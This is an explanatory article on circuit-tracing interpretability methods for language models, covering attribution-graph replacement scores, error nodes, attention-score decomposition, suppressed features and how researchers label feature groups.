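A graph's replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The rest begins at error nodes, which have no inputs. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph built with cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61, so error nodes supplied 39 per cent of the influence. With single-layer transcoders, they supplied 63 per cent.

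Completeness on this prompt was almost the same for the two types, at 0.80 and 0.78. The replacement scores differ more because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, a three-step path retains about half of the influence (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Cross-layer transcoders lose less influence to errors because their paths are shorter.

Ameisen and colleagues also switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is useful agreement, though some of it may come from the direct effects that the experiment makes almost certain.

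These measures don't show whether a person will learn anything from a graph. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and even those graphs cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In poems, they found features for a planned rhyme only about half the time. They can't tell whether the model had no plan in the other cases or the transcoder had no feature for it.

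Error nodes can also hide the most important part of a computation. In one test, the researchers scrambled the letters in a request for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety.

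Researchers can now check the method on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a public software library for making the graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Training the Llama transcoder took 17 hours on eight GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues give a figure of about 3,800 GPU-hours for the larger Gemma 2 9B.

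High scores don't guarantee that two methods will describe a mechanism the same way. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders to GPT-2's completion of date ranges, which Dunefsky and colleagues had studied with single-layer transcoders. Goodfire concluded that the transcoders find interesting structure, but also saw hints that sparse replacement models may break a mechanism into different parts.

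### Why the model attends where it does

Like detached Jacobians, the graphs hold attention patterns fixed and don't explain them, so for some prompts they miss the whole explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

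Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by breaking down the attention scores themselves. Before softmax, the score that one token gives another is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens and W_QK is a fixed matrix for each attention head. If one writes both vectors as sums of SAE features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for constants and errors. Each pair contributes

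aᵢ bⱼ · vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of the two features, and vᵢ and uⱼ are their directions. With activations of 2 and 3 and a fixed factor of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the pairs showed that some heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in these heads' attention score calculations, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer, but error nodes still hid much of how the model had determined which answer was correct.

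Two graphs can also look similar when the important difference lies in attention. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when the question says red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from fairly general features at "banana", which didn't explain the difference. But the inputs came through different attention heads. One group of heads responds when the colour fits the object, and the other when it doesn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

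To identify which heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. An edge then crosses only one attention layer, but its effect through the MLP is no longer linear and may apply only to that prompt. Breaking down an attention score also doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the other tokens.

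Other groups have replaced or analysed attention in different ways. Researchers at OpenMOSS developed graphs in which a sparse substitute for attention has its own nodes. These graphs list the pairs of features that make each attention node attend to a particular token, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers them for Qwen3-1.7B. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the small sets of directions that attention uses to pass information from one token to another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes the space in which a head compares tokens, splits it into a few readable parts, and measures how much of the attention score they leave unexplained.

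### Features that stayed silent

An attribution graph normally includes only active features, but an answer may also depend on a feature being suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default when it replies to a user, but features for familiar people and facts suppress them. When Haiku correctly answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph.

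The researchers found the relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including features that were active in either case. This works when there is a suitable comparison, but without one there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. For future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones respond.

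### From one prompt to many

Comparing graphs may also lead readers to underestimate how many features a model shares across similar prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

The fixed weights between transcoder features aren't tied to one prompt, but some of them link features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens and found that this was true of a significant proportion of even the very largest positive weights. They reduced this interference by multiplying each weight V_ij, from feature i to feature j, by a measure of how strongly the two features occur together:

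V_ij · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

With this correction, many more of the top connections made sense. However, if feature i always switches feature j off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives zero however strong the effect is. Restricting the analysis to one subject avoids the problem. Among features active on two-digit sums, most connections were interpretable without any correction.

### Who decides what the boxes mean?

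The simplified diagrams in these papers depend on which features people choose to group together. Transcoders often split a concept into more features than the explanation needs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore have to combine several features, and the set would differ from prompt to prompt.

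Labels can also be wrong. The researchers thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, until they plotted the addition features on all 10,000 sums and found that it was for adding 6 and 9. Most subjects can't be checked this completely. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

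Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features using their activity across several prompts. It then compares the effect of changing a labelled group with the effect of changing the same number of random features in each layer, chosen from outside the groups. Changing only the labelled group would be a weaker test, since a large enough change to almost any set of features might alter the answer.
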